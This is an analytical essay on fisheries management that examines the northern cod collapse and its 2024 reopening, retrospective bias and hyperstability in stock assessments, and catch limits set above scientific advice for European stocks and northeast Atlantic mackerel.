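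The closure put some 30,000 people out of work. The minister in 1989 had been warned, but he avoided the smaller, certain losses of a quota cut and risked a larger loss that was likely but not certain. Comparing the two losses is a little unfair to him, because he could not know how quickly the stock would fall, and a cut then might not have saved it.

In 1990 the Harris panel urged the government to reduce fishing at once and then bring it down to the target rate. The government responded with a plan to lower the quota in small steps. By 1991 the quota no longer restrained the fleet as a whole, which could land only about 172,000 of the 190,000 tonnes it was allowed.

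While it was still setting large quotas, the government was already paying to help workers as the fishery shrank, which makes it hard to believe that it still thought the stock was sound. A Memorial University chronology lists a five-year programme to create permanent jobs for displaced fishery workers in November 1990, a scheme to help older plant workers leave the industry in June 1991, and another aid package that October.

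In 1997 three fishery scientists, Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, accused the department's officials of keeping scientific doubt and dissent from the public, which made the advice look more certain than it was. Scientists at the department published a rebuttal. If the accusation is right, some of the people who set the quotas of the mid-1980s may have had reason to distrust the good readings, which would make the two periods less distinct. It does little to excuse the later quotas, because the formal advice contained the bad news by 1989.

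The case therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a comfortable margin weakens a limit. In the mid-1980s managers applied a reasonable rule to an overestimate of the stock. After 1989 the estimates fell, but managers did not become strict again, which is what one would expect if political pressure determined the quotas. The false margin did most of its damage by leading companies and towns to build for catches that the stock could not support, which made the quotas hard to cut later.

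### Cold water, hunger or nets

When the minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery in July 1992, he presented the collapse as sudden. The government's release, *Northern Cod Moratorium*, reported that scientists had found a drastic fall in the stock over the previous 12 to 18 months. Such a rapid fall gave people reason to look for a cause besides fishing. The early 1990s were the coldest period in those waters for seven decades, and capelin, the small fish that cod depend on, collapsed in 1991.

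Scientists at the time disagreed about what caused the collapse. Hutchings and Myers (1994) argued that overfishing alone explained it, and noted that the stock had survived earlier cold periods. Government biologists had blamed natural deaths, but they had assumed that a survey's errors for fish of different ages were independent. If a survey misses cod, it will tend to miss cod of every age, and many fish will then seem to have died. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for this in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (1994), they found no support for a jump in natural mortality.

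Later work by Myers and others supported the same conclusion. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) traced the decline of several stocks to increased fishing. It found that the surviving spawners could still produce plenty of replacements and that fleets took a growing share of the fish as the stocks shrank. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse*, presented evidence against the view that too few young fish had joined the Canadian stocks.

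The department's current model has revived the other view. It estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 in about 1992 to 1994. Without fishing, at least 67 of every 100 fish would survive a year at the lower rate, but only about 8 at the peak. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) links part of the spike to the loss of capelin and cites research on starvation. It also says that some of these "natural" deaths may be fish that crews caught and did not report. A model that includes only the reported catch will count unreported catch as natural deaths.

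Noel Cadigan, who had helped to argue against natural mortality as the cause in 1994, built the model behind this later work. The question is still open, and probably both causes contributed. But cold and hunger don't excuse the managers. For most of the four decades before the collapse, fishing killed more adult cod than everything else combined, and the stock was already much smaller than it need have been when the bad years came. The quotas of the 1980s had used up the buffer that was meant to absorb such bad luck.

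### A danger point that moved

The closure was meant to last two years but lasted thirty-two, although small inshore fisheries continued for most of that time. Its end shows how a safety margin can appear without many more fish.

Canadian scientists call the level below which a stock suffers serious harm its *limit reference point*. A stock below that level is in the "critical zone", one somewhat above it is in the "cautious zone", and one well above it is in the "healthy zone". From 2010 the limit reference point for northern cod was the average total weight of spawning fish in the 1980s, which Memorial University's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery* gives as 851,000 tonnes in 2019. The stock was less than half of that.

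In October 2023 a scientific review replaced the old danger point for northern cod. The reviewers had extended their model back to 1954, which let them estimate how the number of young cod depends on the number of spawners, and so which stock size would give the largest sustainable catch. They set the new danger point at 40 per cent of that size, in line with national guidance. The estimate for 2021 rose from 0.52 to 1.16 times the danger point, although the estimated weight of spawning cod fell slightly, from 411,000 tonnes in the old model to 368,000 in the new one. The reviewers wrote that the better status came from the lower danger point and not from more cod.

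Those figures imply that the danger point fell from about 790,000 tonnes to about 317,000, or about 40 per cent of its old level. In its assessment the following March, the department described the old point as roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one, which cannot be right on these numbers.

People had reasons to want this change. The union, which had campaigned for several years for a new model and a new reference point, welcomed it in FFAW-Unifor's *Turning the Tide* (2023). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Terms of Reference* for the meeting shows that the law requires a rebuilding plan for a stock at or below its danger point, and that the department was working on one when the review began. But the scientific case was respectable. The 1980s average had been a stand-in, chosen when the model covered only the years since 1983. Oceans North, which had sent someone to the meeting, responded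 by supporting evidence-based management in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023).

The new danger point also keeps falling. It depends on the model's estimate of how productive the stock is. When more cod die of natural causes, the model gives a lower estimate of the stock the sea can support, and the danger point drops. Worse conditions for cod therefore make the same weight of cod look safer. Department scientists warned of this in 2024, and in 2026 they acknowledged that the stock's status had tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in its weight justified.

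### From 13,000 tonnes to 59,000

The commercial fishery returned within nine months of the review. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) estimated the stock at 342,000 tonnes, with a 22 per cent chance that it was still in the critical zone. It found that the stock had no better than an even chance of growing at any level of catch, including zero.

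Officials gave the fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, three options in a memo of 6 May 2024, according to court documents described in FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). They recommended the first, which was to keep the small inshore fishery at 13,000 tonnes. The second was a commercial fishery of 15,000 tonnes. They cautioned that the third, a commercial fishery of 18,000 tonnes that included offshore trawlers, might raise the risk of the stock falling into the critical zone, but Lebouthillier chose it. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that political advisers in her office had called reopening "politically a victory".

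Cadigan, by then at Memorial University, told the CBC that he was "baffled". According to the same report, carried by Saving Seafood (2024), the officials had assured the minister that reopening would comply with the Fisheries Act. The government explained in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) that it had weighed the science alongside the views of those affected and the needs of coastal communities, and that other Canadian stocks in the cautious zone also had commercial fisheries.

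The added risk was small. The scientists projected that raising the total catch by half would increase the chance of decline by 2027 from 67 to 69 per cent, and the chance of ending in the critical zone from 47 to 49 per cent. Lack of food affected these fish far more than fishing did. The catch also stayed within the limit, because the department paused the fishery after about a month, when landings came close to it.

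Larger increases followed. The table gives the estimate behind each decision and the danger point that the department's figures imply. The chance of decline is given for catches ranging from zero to double the previous year's.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Implied danger point (tonnes) | Stock ÷ danger point | Chance of decline in three years | Canadian quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
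| 2024 | 342,000 | 276,000 | 1.24 | 62–71% | 18,000 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 259,000 | 2.02 | 59–71% | 38,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 238,000 | 2.28 | 21–53% | 59,000 |

The 2025 increase looks the least justified of the three. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), the government defended it by saying that the stock was stable and "in a healthier state than previously understood". But the department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) still projected that the stock was more likely than not to decline, even with no fishing. The scientists also reported a retrospective bias, a steady drift in past estimates as new data arrive, and believed it made the stock look smaller than it was.

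A year later the scientists found an error in the opposite direction. Fishers return tags from marked cod, and the model uses these returns to estimate the share of the stock being caught. Catches had risen but tag returns had not, so the model estimated that the fleet was taking a small share of a very large stock. Fishers may instead have been sending in fewer of the tags they found. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) left out the tag data from 2020 onwards while the scientists looked for the cause. The stock estimate for 2025 fell from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000, and the estimate for 2022 fell from 541,000 to 284,000. The minister had doubled the quota based on the earlier estimate for 2025, which was about 17 per cent higher than the revised one.

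In 2026, the stock had an estimated 70 per cent chance of being in the healthy zone, and the quota went up by 55 per cent. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) put the total harvest at 12 per cent of the stock.

### Is it happening again?

In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, the conservation group Oceana Canada attributes the stock's "healthy" label largely to changed reference points, and the arithmetic supports this. The healthy zone begins at twice the danger point, which now puts it at about 476,000 tonnes. Under the danger point set by the 2023 review, it would begin at about 634,000 tonnes, and the stock would still be in the cautious zone. Under the danger point used before that review, the stock would be in the critical zone.

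The quota has also grown much faster than the stock. Between the 2024 and 2026 decisions, the stock estimate rose by 58 per cent and the quota more than tripled, so the fleet is now allowed to take about twice as large a share of the stock. A simple harvest control rule would have kept that share the same. Canada has no such rule for northern cod because the department has yet to define a maximum harvest rate for the stock, so nobody can check whether the ministers' decisions complied with one.

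According to the department's latest model, the stock grew from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. Capelin are also near their highest level since the collapse, and the cod are in better condition than they were. Oceana therefore goes too far when it denies any meaningful increase in the number of cod. In the 1980s, inshore fishers reported decline while the assessments showed growth. Now FFAW-Unifor (2026) reports that harvesters have been seeing a recovery for years. Because harvesters stand to gain from larger quotas, their reports are weaker evidence than they were when fishers were calling for restraint, but at least the indicators no longer conflict as they did then.

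The new quota of 59,000 tonnes is also a quarter of the 1989 quota, and the projections give roughly a 5 per cent chance that catches at about the new level would put the stock in the critical zone by 2029. The scientists publish their doubts with their estimates, and when they found the tagging problem, their correction lowered the estimates of past stocks. In 1989, by contrast, ministers had an estimate of serious decline and allowed nearly double the advised catch.

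The 2024 reopening resembles the early 1980s in one respect, because the union and the industry had wanted larger quotas for years and got them as soon as there was an apparent safety margin. While the stock was officially critical, the department kept quotas small. In 2018 it cut the quota for what was then a small inshore fishery by 25 per cent, or about 3,000 tonnes, after the stock estimate fell by about 30 per cent. The offshore fleet, which the moratorium had shut out from 1992 until 2024, now has a quota of more than 11,000 tonnes, and the government is promoting a year-round industry. If the estimate fell by 30 per cent now, the total quota would have to be cut by nearly 18,000 tonnes just to keep the catch at the same share of the stock, and no agreed rule obliges a minister to make that cut.

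## Why do fish stocks look healthier than they are?

In the mid-1980s the managers of northern cod applied a fairly cautious rule but still allowed overfishing, because their stock assessments were far too high. Any count of fish will be somewhat wrong, but two common errors make stocks look healthier than they are, and both tend to do the most damage when a stock is already in trouble. Boats can keep catching fish at nearly the old rate while the population falls, and scientists' first estimate of a stock is often higher than their later estimates for the same year.

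### Good fishing on a shrinking stock

The cheapest indicator of a fish stock is the catch rate, meaning the fish landed per hour of trawling or per angler's trip. Scientists often describe its relation to the stock with the formula

I = qB^b,

where I is the catch rate, B the biomass (the total weight of the stock) and q a constant that reflects how efficient the fishing is. If b is 1, catch rates fall in step with the stock. If b is below 1 they lag behind the decline, which is called *hyperstability*.

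If b = 0.5, the catch rate follows the square root of the stock, so when the stock is down to 36 per cent of its starting size, the catch rate is still 60 per cent of its starting level. Suppose the stock began at 250,000 tonnes and the authorities fixed the quota at 20 per cent of that, or 50,000 tonnes. Once the stock has fallen to 90,000 tonnes, the same quota takes 56 per cent of it. A harvest control rule that kept the quota at 20 per cent of the estimated stock would reduce the damage but not prevent it. Managers who judged the stock by the catch rate would believe that 150,000 tonnes remained and cut the quota to 30,000 tonnes, which is a third of the actual stock.

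The warning also comes late. In this example, the stock has lost 64 per cent of its fish by the time catch rates have dropped by 40 points. Catch rates drop by another 40 points as the stock loses a further 32 per cent of the original fish, leaving only 4 per cent.

Fish and fishers both contribute to the lag. Many species gather in the habitats they prefer, so boats that go there find them as dense as ever. Cary Institute's *The fishing is good, then it's gone* describes a whole-lake experiment in which researchers traced hyperstability to these preferences. Crews also buy better equipment, which raises q. If q rises by 3.5 per cent a year, catch rates will stay level while the stock halves over 20 years, even if b is exactly 1.

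In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared 297 series of commercial catch rates with research surveys of the same fish. Their average estimates of b lay between 0.64 and 0.75. At 0.7, a stock reduced to 36 per cent of its starting size would show catch rates at 49 per cent of their starting level. Managers who relied on those catch rates would overestimate the stock by more than a third, a smaller error than in the example above.

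Some fisheries are much worse. In *The illusion of plenty*, Erisman, Allen and colleagues (2011) studied kelp bass and barred sand bass off southern California, where only anglers may catch them. Both species gather to spawn in summer at places skippers know well, and anglers took about 80 per cent of the year's catch in those months. To measure the stocks without relying on anglers, the researchers used records of fish sucked into the cooling systems of three coastal power stations, and divers' counts of kelp bass on two reefs.

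According to the power-station records, both species fell by 90 per cent or more after 1980. For kelp bass, Erisman and colleagues estimated b at 0.46, so a 90 per cent fall in the stock would appear as a fall of about 65 per cent in catch rates. For barred sand bass, they found no relation between catch rates and the stock. Catch rates held roughly steady until 2003 and then collapsed, and by 2008 the annual catch was 97 per cent below its 2000 level.

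The limit of ten bass per angler per day, none shorter than 12 inches, had not changed since 1959. Assessments in the early 1990s judged both fisheries sustainable, so officials had no apparent reason to tighten it. Overfishing was probably not the only cause of the decline, since the water had also become warmer and less productive. The fish at the power stations were slightly smaller than most adults, so they are an imperfect measure of the spawning stock, although the power-station data for kelp bass matched the divers' counts well.

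### One flounder, assessed again and again

Scientists can avoid much of this trouble by running their own surveys, but assessments that use surveys can still overestimate the stock. *Retrospective bias* is a consistent gap between the first estimate for a given year and later estimates for that year, made with more data.

Fish stocks can look healthier than they are because the most recent year is the hardest to estimate. Scientists might believe, for example, that 10 million young fish hatched in a certain year. If boats catch 4 million of them over the next decade and then no more turn up, there were only about 4 million to begin with, ignoring natural deaths, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the early years the estimate depends on surveys and on assumptions about how many fish die naturally. If an assumption is wrong in the same direction every year, the first estimates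 will be too.

The yellowtail flounder of Georges Bank, a fishing ground shared by the United States and Canada, shows how large the revisions can be. Around 2000, scientists estimated the adult stock for 1999 at 33,500 tonnes and thought it was rebuilding well. *Stock Assessment of Georges Bank Yellowtail Flounder for 2012* (Legault, Alade and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the stock peaked during that recovery at only 10,900 tonnes, in 2003. The table shows the share of fully grown fish that boats caught each year, converted from the fishing rates in these assessments. The target was about 20 per cent.

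| Year | Share caught, as first estimated | Share caught, as estimated in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11% | Between 37% and 57% |
| 2010 | Under 20% | 35% |
| 2011 | 24% | 42%, if the usual revision followed |

In 1999, the fleets seemed to be taking about half of what the target allowed, but by the later estimate they were taking nearly two to nearly three times the target. Part of the revision for 2010 corrected a mistake in the survey data, but the rest followed the same pattern as before.

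Scientists had known about the bias for years and tried to remove it. After a review in 2005, they split the survey data in the model into separate series before and after 1995. This amounted to assuming that research vessels had suddenly become about four times better at catching yellowtail, although nothing in how the vessels operated could explain this. The adjustment suppressed the bias until 2011, when it returned. Legault and colleagues then looked for other remedies. One that worked was to assume that natural mortality had jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 in 2005, which would mean that, without fishing, about 41 of every 100 fish survived a year, down from 82. They knew of no biological reason for such a jump.

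They recommended against basing the 2013 quota on the unadjusted model. They advised a quota of about 200 tonnes, down from 1,150 in 2012, to be fairly sure that the fishing rate would be below the target and the stock would grow.

The stock has not recovered. *Georges Bank Yellowtail Flounder Assessment Update 2025* (2025) puts the spawning stock in 2024 at between about 500 and 1,000 tonnes, this time with no major retrospective bias. Overfishing cannot be the whole explanation, because the stock stayed low even when catches were very small. The two countries together caught only 14 tonnes in 2020, according to the Transboundary Resources Assessment Committee's *Georges Bank Yellowtail Flounder* (2021).

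### 230 stocks with hindsight

Yellowtail flounder is an extreme case, and a single stock cannot show whether assessments are generally too optimistic. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) examined 986 assessments of 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. It compared each older assessment's estimate for its final year, the one managers would have acted on, with the estimate for that same year in the stock's most recent assessment. This gave 756 pairs.

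The study measured each stock as a fraction of its largest recorded size. It classed a stock as overfished below 40 per cent of that maximum and collapsed below 10 per cent. Many scientists expect a stock to start producing too few young when it falls to around 20 per cent.

On average, the older assessments overstated this fraction by 11.5 per cent. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. An error of that size would do little harm, since a manager aiming to take 20 per cent of a stock would take about 22 per cent. But 17 per cent of the older estimates were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5 per cent were more than double.

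The error also depended on the state of the stock. Edgar and colleagues used a statistical model to compare estimates with those made 14 years later. For collapsed stocks, the original estimate was twice the later one, and for stocks at their historical maximum it was about a fifth below it. Assessments were also more optimistic where the sea was warming quickly, and less so where scientists had many years of data. Recent assessments were no less biased than older ones.

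For overfished stocks, the overestimate was concentrated in the latest year, which produces what Edgar and colleagues call a *phantom recovery*. Suppose a stock stays at 20 per cent of its maximum for years. The assessment is correct for the earlier years but puts the latest at 26 per cent, so the graph turns upwards at the end. The next year's assessment corrects that figure to 20 but puts the new latest year at 26. Each assessment therefore shows a recovery that has just begun, even though the stock has not grown. A manager who looks at the graph will think that the stock is larger than it is and that current limits are working.

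Edgar and colleagues then asked how the 230 stocks would look if the latest assessments contained the same errors as earlier ones. They estimated how biased each stock's current figure would look with ten years' hindsight, then corrected the figure by that amount.

| State of the stock | Latest assessments | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% of its maximum | 41 | 53 |
| Collapsed (below 10%) | 13 | 24 |

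The second row is the source of the widely repeated claim that 85 per cent more stocks have collapsed than scientists recognise. That is 11 more stocks out of 230, and it is a projection, because nobody has yet made the assessments that would confirm it.

### Is the newer estimate the better one?

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study in *Science*, fisheries scientists Froese and Pauly (2024) blame standard assessment models for assuming that depleted stocks are more productive than they are. These models can have more than 40 settings. Scientists cannot measure many of them, so they use values that have worked before. Froese and Pauly recommend returning to simpler models and, when the estimates are very uncertain, setting catches by the lower end of the estimated range. Edgar and colleagues did not compare types of model, so their results do not show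 whether this explanation is right.

Edgar and colleagues found that the number of stocks below the 20 per cent mark would rise by 29 per cent, from 41 to 53. Froese and Pauly also misstate this result in their commentary, writing that 29 per cent of the stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), a press release from Froese's institute, GEOMAR, repeats the claim as "almost a third".

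Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, called the findings "invalid" in a press report carried by Saving Seafood. One of his reasons was that the newest assessment may be as wrong as the one it replaces. Edgar and colleagues had argued in their paper that the newest assessment should be more accurate on average because it uses more years of data.

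Cadrin is right that the newest figure can also be wrong. In 2025, for example, scientists believed that bias in their model made the northern cod stock look too small. But if old and new assessments were equally unreliable and neither tended to be too high or too low, the older figure would be higher for about half the stocks, and it was higher for two thirds. Either older assessments tended to be too high or newer ones tend to be too low. The first is more likely because newer assessments have more data.

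The result for depleted stocks is more open to doubt because of how Edgar and colleagues sorted the stocks. They used the latest assessment both to decide which stocks were overfished and to judge the earlier estimates. If the latest assessment of a healthy stock is too low by chance, the stock may be classed as overfished, and its earlier estimates will look too high. A stock whose latest assessment is too high will seem healthy, and its earlier estimates will look too low. Chance errors alone would therefore produce some of the pattern they found. They got much the same result when they re-sorted the stocks by their condition five years earlier, but this is only partly reassuring if that condition also came from the latest assessment. This problem does not affect the average across all 230 stocks.

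In the same press report, Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington raised the more practical objection that many managers already review past estimates and correct for bias. The advice on yellowtail flounder for 2013 supports his point. But GEOMAR points to North Sea sole, for which assessments showed phantom recoveries in 2018 and 2021 while catches stayed high, and Froese complains that known overestimates still go uncorrected.

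Correcting for bias is also less reliable than it sounds. In *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish and its impact*, Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) found that the bias visible in an assessment at the time was a poor guide to how wrong it would turn out to be. The 2008 assessment of cod in the Gulf of Maine showed a bias of only about 20 per cent, yet its estimate was nearly four times the later figure. An assessment of yellowtail flounder further south showed a bias of about 100 per cent, but its estimate was only 22 per cent too high.

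Even the lower end of the range was too high for the Georges Bank flounder. Legault and colleagues' model put the spawning stock in 2011 at 4,600 tonnes, with an 80 per cent interval from 3,800 to 5,700. Correcting for the usual bias lowered the estimate to 1,700. The interval covers only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Buffers that grow with an assessment's stated uncertainty, as the Gulf Council's do, will be too small whenever that uncertainty is understated.

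Pew's *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* acknowledges that it is unsettled how common the bias is, even though Pew supports two of the study's authors. The 230 stocks are among the best documented in the world. Hilborn estimates that about half of all stocks have no assessment, so they have no first estimate to compare with a later one.

### Overfishing within the quota

If the estimate of a stock's size is too high, a fleet can stay within its quota and still overfish. Wiedenmann and Jensen distinguished this problem from poor enforcement by using two ratios, actual catch to target catch and actual fishing rate to target fishing rate. If a fleet fishes at twice the target rate, the cause is excess catch when it has also caught twice its target, but a target set too high when it has caught only half.

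Wiedenmann and Jensen compared catches and fishing rates with their targets for cod, haddock, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish off New England from 2004 to 2014. On average, catches were 29 per cent below their targets, while fishing rates were 151 per cent above theirs. Average catches exceeded the target for only two stocks. For Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, fleets caught 30 per cent less than the target but fished at more than five times the intended rate. Overestimates of the number of fish were the largest source of error in nearly three quarters of the projections they re-ran. In other cases, scientists had expected more young fish, or heavier fish, than there turned out to be.

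If the reported catches were accurate, more inspectors would have done little to protect these stocks. Similarly, a better stock assessment does little to stop a fleet from ignoring a correct quota.

The mistakes reduced the fleets' earnings as well as the fish stocks. Wiedenmann and Jensen calculated what would have happened if boats had fished nine of the stocks at the target rates from 2004. Catches in the first year would have been 45 per cent lower, a loss of $54 million. By 2007 they would have matched the actual catch, and by 2014 they would have been more than double it. Over the whole period the fleets would have earned $126 million more, though about two thirds of that would have come from one haddock stock. In The Conversation (2024), Edgar describes a similar cost in Australia, where the federal government set aside about A$24 million to buy back fishing permits. He thinks it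 could probably have avoided this if accurate models had revealed the depletion a decade earlier.

Pressure and weak enforcement can also distort stock estimates. Scientists must choose values for things they can hardly observe, such as natural mortality, and Edgar and colleagues suspect that some choose values that fit their expectations. They also warn of pressure to select the most optimistic scenario. An estimate that is too high for either reason is not an innocent error, though they cannot tell from their data how often either happens.

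Unreported catches may also make stocks look healthier than they are. If crews hide part of what they land, the fleet appears to have kept within its quota, and scientists work from false figures. Wiedenmann and Jensen could not say why the New England assessments were too high. For the Georges Bank flounder, Legault and colleagues tried multiplying recent catches by as much as five, and even that did not remove the whole bias. Hidden catches alone are therefore unlikely to explain the bias for that stock, though they may have contributed to it.

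## Are catch limits broken more often when stocks look healthy?

Mistaken estimates explain how a fleet can overfish within its quota, but not why governments often set quotas higher than their scientists advise, as Canada did for northern cod in 1989. The available figures, most of them European, suggest that quotas tend to exceed the advice most when scientists ask for a cut. If a comfortable margin were the main reason, quotas should exceed the advice most when stocks look healthy.

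A quota above the advice does not always break a limit, but it is the easiest departure to count across many stocks and years.

### European quotas and the advice

Most of the scientific advice on European quotas comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental research body. *Landing the blame*, a study of how EU member states influence quotas, found that ministers set them an average of 20 per cent above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. Quotas exceeded the advice by the most tonnes for Denmark and the United Kingdom, and by the largest percentages for Spain and Portugal.

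According to the campaign group Pew Charitable Trusts (2016), ministers set 56 of 95 catch limits in north-western waters above scientific advice for 2015 and 43 of 90 for 2016. Fewer limits exceeded the advice in 2016, but the average excess on those limits rose from 72 to 88 per cent. Pew's *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* (2020) reports that 42 per cent of limits across the north-east Atlantic exceeded the advice for 2019 and 48 per cent for 2020, the EU's deadline for ending overfishing.

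Counts of catch limits set above scientific advice depend on how researchers match quotas to that advice. For 2019, Pew's analysts first reported 45 of 110 limits above advice, while the New Economics Foundation, a think-tank, found 55 of 120, according to a report carried by Saving Seafood. The UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* explains that quota areas rarely coincide with the stocks that scientists assess.

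These totals do not separate stocks by how healthy they looked, so they can't settle the question. The nearest evidence compares how often limits follow two kinds of scientific advice. Scientists advise the catch that would give the largest sustainable yield when they have good data, and give more cautious "precautionary" advice when they don't. *Taking stock 2022* (2022), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, found that limits for 2022 followed largest-yield advice in more than 80 per cent of cases and precautionary advice in only 42 per cent. In most years before 2020, limits had followed precautionary advice less than 20 per cent of the time. Ministers seem more willing to overrule scientists who are unsure than those who report a healthy stock.

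ClientEarth also found that the EU and the UK exceeded advice more often for bycatch, the fish that boats catch unintentionally, than for target species. Many bycatch stocks are in a dire state, which seems to be evidence against the idea that limits are enforced less strictly when stocks look healthy. But the EU and the UK may be exceeding the advice for these stocks because of the safety margin in a plentiful stock that swims with them, as in the mixed fisheries that the National Research Council described.

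Measuring the excess as a percentage of the advised catch also makes ministers look worse in bad years. Suppose the quota matches the scientific advice of 100,000 tonnes. The advice then falls to 50,000, and ministers set a quota of 75,000 to limit the cut. The excess rises from nothing to 50 per cent, although the quota has fallen by a quarter. When the advice rises, ministers can follow it without upsetting anyone. North Sea herring fits this pattern. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES recommends 30% reduction in North Sea herring quota for 2026* gives the advised catch as 287,772 tonnes. The EU, Norway and the UK then set a total of 328,556 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *ICES boosts North Sea herring catch advice*. That was 14 per cent more than advised, but below the previous year's advice.

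A stock can also look healthy to fishers while scientists think it is in trouble. On the Faroe Plateau, boats are projected to land nearly 11,000 tonnes of cod in 2026, well above the advised catch of 6,075 tonnes. Local.fo's *Extreme cod quota proposal sparks debate over fisheries advice* (2026) reports that strong catches have made many in the industry doubt the scientists, who now advise only 552 tonnes for 2027. Critics also say that the cod recovered even though politicians largely ignored some earlier calls for cuts. The scientists' indicator shows no safety margin, but strong catches and memories of past recoveries make it seem that there is one. Good catches are weak evidence of a healthy stock, as the California bass fisheries showed, though the critics may be right that some past advice was too pessimistic.

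### Mackerel, in plenty and in decline

Northeast Atlantic mackerel is a better test, because ICES publishes the advice, the quotas and the catch for each year, and the stock has both boomed and collapsed. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) found that catches had exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent since 2010. The coastal states have not agreed on how to share the fish in that time, so each has set its own quota. The table compares the sum of those quotas with the advice, using the top of the range where ICES advised one.

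| Year | Spawning stock, as estimated in 2025 (million tonnes) | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of quotas (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.3 | 694,000 | 683,000 | −2% |
| 2010 | 8.9 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 55% |
| 2014 | 12.9 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 38% |
| 2018 | 8.7 | 551,000 | 998,000 | 81% |
| 2020 | 6.4 | 922,000 | 1,091,000 | 18% |
| 2023 | 4.2 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 52% |
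| 2025 | 2.7 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 32% |

In the first half of this history, a healthier stock appears to have made governments less careful about limits. From 2000 to 2004, the spawning stock was between 2.3 and 3.4 million tonnes, and governments set quotas within 8 per cent of what scientists advised, although boats caught about 15 per cent more than the advised amount. By 2010 the stock had roughly tripled, and quotas were far above the advice.

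But quotas continued to exceed the advised catch as the stock shrank. From 2020 to 2023 governments increased their combined quotas by 9 per cent, while the advised catch fell by 15 per cent and the stock by 35 per cent. In 2024 and 2025, when the stock was about as small as it had been in the early 2000s, quotas were still about a third above the advised catch.

Quotas also exceeded the advised catch by less in years when the advised catch rose. Between 2011 and 2025 it rose in five years, when the average excess was 30 per cent, and fell in ten, when the average was 47 per cent. Leaving out 2019, when the gap was unusually small, raises the average for the years of rising advice to 34 per cent. With so few years the difference is only suggestive, and part of it comes from how the percentage is calculated, but it is not what one would expect if good news were loosening the limits.

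### Who owns the mackerel?

The dispute over shares fits the timing better. The Thünen-Institut, a German government research institute, reports in its *Erläuterung des ICES Advice für 2026* that mackerel began to range more widely on their summer feeding migrations from the late 2000s, as the stock grew and the climate changed. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 159,263 in 2011. The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011, and Greenland, which had hardly fished mackerel before, caught 78,581 tonnes in 2014. The older fishing nations did not cut their own quotas to offset these catches.

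No country gains much by cutting its catch alone. A recent agreement gives Iceland a 10.5 per cent share. If future catches follow the agreement and Iceland leaves 1,000 tonnes in the sea, it forgoes the full 1,000 tonnes, but about 895 of them go to others. A country that expects a settlement based on past catches has a further reason to fish hard now. This reasoning holds whether the stock is large or small, and quotas exceeded the advice in every year from 2010 to 2025.

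In 2014 boats caught 1.40 million tonnes against declared quotas of 1.39 million, and from 2020 to 2024 the total catch was below the sum of the quotas. Most of the excess therefore came from the quotas governments had set, and more inspectors at sea could not have prevented it.

Abundance still played a part, because it helped bring the fish into new waters, which created new claimants. It also meant that disagreement over quotas did less immediate harm to the stock. ICES now estimates that in 2014, when quotas were 38 per cent above the advice, the fishing rate was still 28 per cent below the level that gives the largest sustainable yield. The rate stayed below that level until 2022. A shortage of young fish explains a good deal of the stock's early decline, since the number of two-year-olds fell from about 27 billion in 2012 to under 4 billion in 2017. By 2024 the fishing rate was about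 40 per cent above the target, because catches had fallen much more slowly than the stock.

Those who set the quotas could not have known all this, because ICES revised its estimates of the stock upwards only in 2025. But a government that ignored the advice in 2014 would have seen no harm from it for years. The lack of visible harm may help explain why the states let the dispute continue for so long, though it does not explain how far they exceeded the advice in any one year.

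### The cut for 2026

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77 per cent less than boats were expected to catch in 2025. The spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 2.74 million tonnes, below the danger point of 3.07 million. The chance that it would still be below that point in 2027 was 50 per cent at the advised catch and 39 per cent even with no fishing.

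WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in the region's international waters, rejected a mackerel catch limit in line with scientific advice. Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the advice, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*.

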